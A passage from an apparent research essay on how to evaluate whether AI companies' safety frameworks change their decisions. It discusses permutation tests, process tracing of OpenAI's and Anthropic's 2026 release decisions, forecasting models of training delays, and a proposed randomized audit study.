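With so few developers, a good way to judge whether a result could be luck is a permutation test, the method that gave odds of 1 in 8,008 for the Frontier Model Forum members' scores. If three of twelve developers adopt, the number of possible groups of three is

$$\binom{12}{3} = 220$$

so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1 in 220, or 0.0045. The adopters get it only if they have the three best results of the twelve. They can finish first, second and seventh and still reach the usual 5% standard exactly, on a test that adds up their ranks. If the last of them finishes eighth, the p-value is 7.3%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a standard of 0.005 for new causal claims, which three adopters out of twelve could meet only with a perfect result.

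With a single adopter among twelve developers, as in a synthetic control study, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 12, or 8.3%, so no result could meet the 5% standard. Measuring more often helps less than it seems to. Measuring twelve developers every month for two years produces 288 rows of data, but there are still only 220 ways to choose three adopters.

Even a low p-value would rule out only luck, not self-selection.

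### Tracing a single decision

Process tracing does without averages and asks whether a framework changed one particular decision. The researcher collects dates, drafts, minutes and testimony, and considers how likely each piece of evidence would be if the framework had made the difference and if it had not. The ratio of those two likelihoods shows how far the evidence should move an open-minded reader:

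$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{framework mattered})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{framework did not matter})}$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's framework caused a delay, and the company then announces that the framework required it. A company might announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it had wanted the delay anyway, so the reader should move only to 60%. Minutes showing that managers meant to go ahead until someone cited the framework would be rarer, perhaps 30% likely in the first case and 2% in the second, but they would move the reader from 50% to 94%. These percentages are invented, but in general the best evidence is hard to explain unless the framework played a part.

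**OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 does not look like a simple success for its framework, because the company's own dates don't fit a sequence in which it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and then paused a training run.

| Decision | Timing | Likely role of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stop research runs of advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Little |
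| Pause some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks | After the incident | Probably small |
| Slow Astra's development and release | Announced 7 August | Large |
| Monitor all use of Astra with tools | Added after the 7 August finding | Large |
| Hold back the largest reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August, restarted 28 August | Mixed |
| Announce that Astra is Critical | 1 September | Not applicable |

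OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced the firm rating. On 7 August, it had preliminary evidence that Astra *might* be Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives both that evidence and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down. In its September update, OpenAI links the two-week pause to the incident, which did not involve Astra.

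The scope of the new rules helps to separate the effect of the incident from that of crossing the Critical threshold. OpenAI required its new monitoring system during reinforcement learning and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol, an earlier model, had not reached Critical, so the threshold can't explain that rule, but the incident can. After 7 August, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all other use of tools by Astra alone. The threshold is a better explanation than the incident for why only Astra needed this.

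The slower release also fits the framework well. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to have the right safeguards before going further, and that the company told the White House about the delay in advance. But managers who saw a model break into well-protected software might have slowed down without any framework. Internal records of what they planned before the finding, and of who argued for what afterwards, would help to show whether the framework made a difference. On current evidence, the framework probably had some effect on how OpenAI treated Astra, but little on the two-week pause.

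In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners that maintain important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The evidence is much clearer in this case. Anthropic states in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and it had little reason to understate its own policy's effect. It had also carried out the policy's risk assessment and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low even with a general release.

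Readers disagreed about what this meant in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. One reading was that the policy had failed to control the release, and another was that the danger lay outside the policy's purpose. Under both readings, the policy's rules did not cause the restriction, so a researcher who listed Mythos Preview as a release restricted by the framework would be crediting the framework with a decision made on other grounds.

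The policy may have contributed indirectly, for instance by helping to build a company that tests its models thoroughly, but that is harder to trace. Anthropic's next step suggests that the restriction depended more on whether safeguards were ready. In June it released a newer model in two forms: Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners.

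A typical problem with process tracing is that the chosen cases favour one side, because companies publicise the delays that make them look responsible.

### Modelling what would have happened

Once a researcher knows why a company made a decision, a model can help estimate the decision's effect. On 30 November 2026, along with the pause on general releases, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the decision.

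The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this figure. The effect is small largely because the delay applies to pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, while Anthropic's other research continues.

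The same model gives larger effects for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build its successors.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposed for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

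These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the years when AI comes to do most AI research. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any single figure, because an error in the model's overall speed would affect all the figures. The conclusion that a short wait does more than a longer training delay would hold despite many such errors.

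Modelling needs no comparison group, which is useful when there are only a dozen companies. But every result depends on assumptions about how AI progress works that nobody can yet check against outcomes. The estimate of two to three days measures time rather than harm, and the value of that time depends on what safety work people finish in it. It also does not measure the effect of Anthropic's framework, because Amodei presented the delay as a choice to meet a higher standard, not as something the policy required.

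### A study that could begin in 2027

A useful experiment is still possible. The six companies that agreed to hire external auditors have set no dates for the audits, so drawing lots for the order would be little trouble for them. If the audits covered the companies' safety frameworks, this would create a stepped-wedge trial like the Norwegian one.

| Part of the study | Plan to register in advance |
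|---|---|
| Question | Does following its framework more closely make a developer's models harder to misuse? |
| Units | The six companies |
| Random element | The order of the audits, with one starting every two months |
| Comparison | Each company before and after its audit starts, relative to companies still waiting |
| Fidelity | Share of due commitments kept, using the version in force at registration |
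| Main outcome | Monthly cost to outside testers of finding a universal jailbreak for biology or cybersecurity |
| Check on the outcome | The same cost for misuse outside the frameworks, such as romance scams |

With a two-month baseline and two months after the last start, the study would take 14 months. Six companies can start in 720 possible orders, so a permutation test would be significant at the 5% level if the actual order ranked among the top 36. Testers would need a larger budget than FAR.AI's, because the study can't detect an improvement in models that the testers already fail to break. They should test each company's main product throughout and record every change of model.

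Two problems could bias the estimate. Auditors will find evidence that outsiders never saw, so fidelity would appear to rise as soon as each audit began. To prevent this, the auditors should also score the earlier months from dated records. If the first company to be audited shares what it learns, the others will improve before their own audits. It would be wrong to keep a serious flaw secret for the sake of a study, but the researchers can record when companies share such findings and analyse those months separately.

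The researchers should also register how they will interpret each result. One reasonable standard is that, relative to companies still waiting, fidelity should rise by at least 10 percentage points and the cost of a jailbreak should at least double. If the cost doubles for romance scams too, the audits are probably making companies more careful in general. If fidelity doesn't rise, the audits have failed and the study can't judge the frameworks. Judging them anyway would be a Type III error. With only six companies, the margin of error may be too wide to support a conclusion, so the researchers should simulate the study beforehand to see how likely that is.

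A clear rise in fidelity would count against the frameworks if the margin of error for the change in the cost of misusing the models excluded a doubling. The companies would be doing more of what they promised, but their models would be little harder to misuse.
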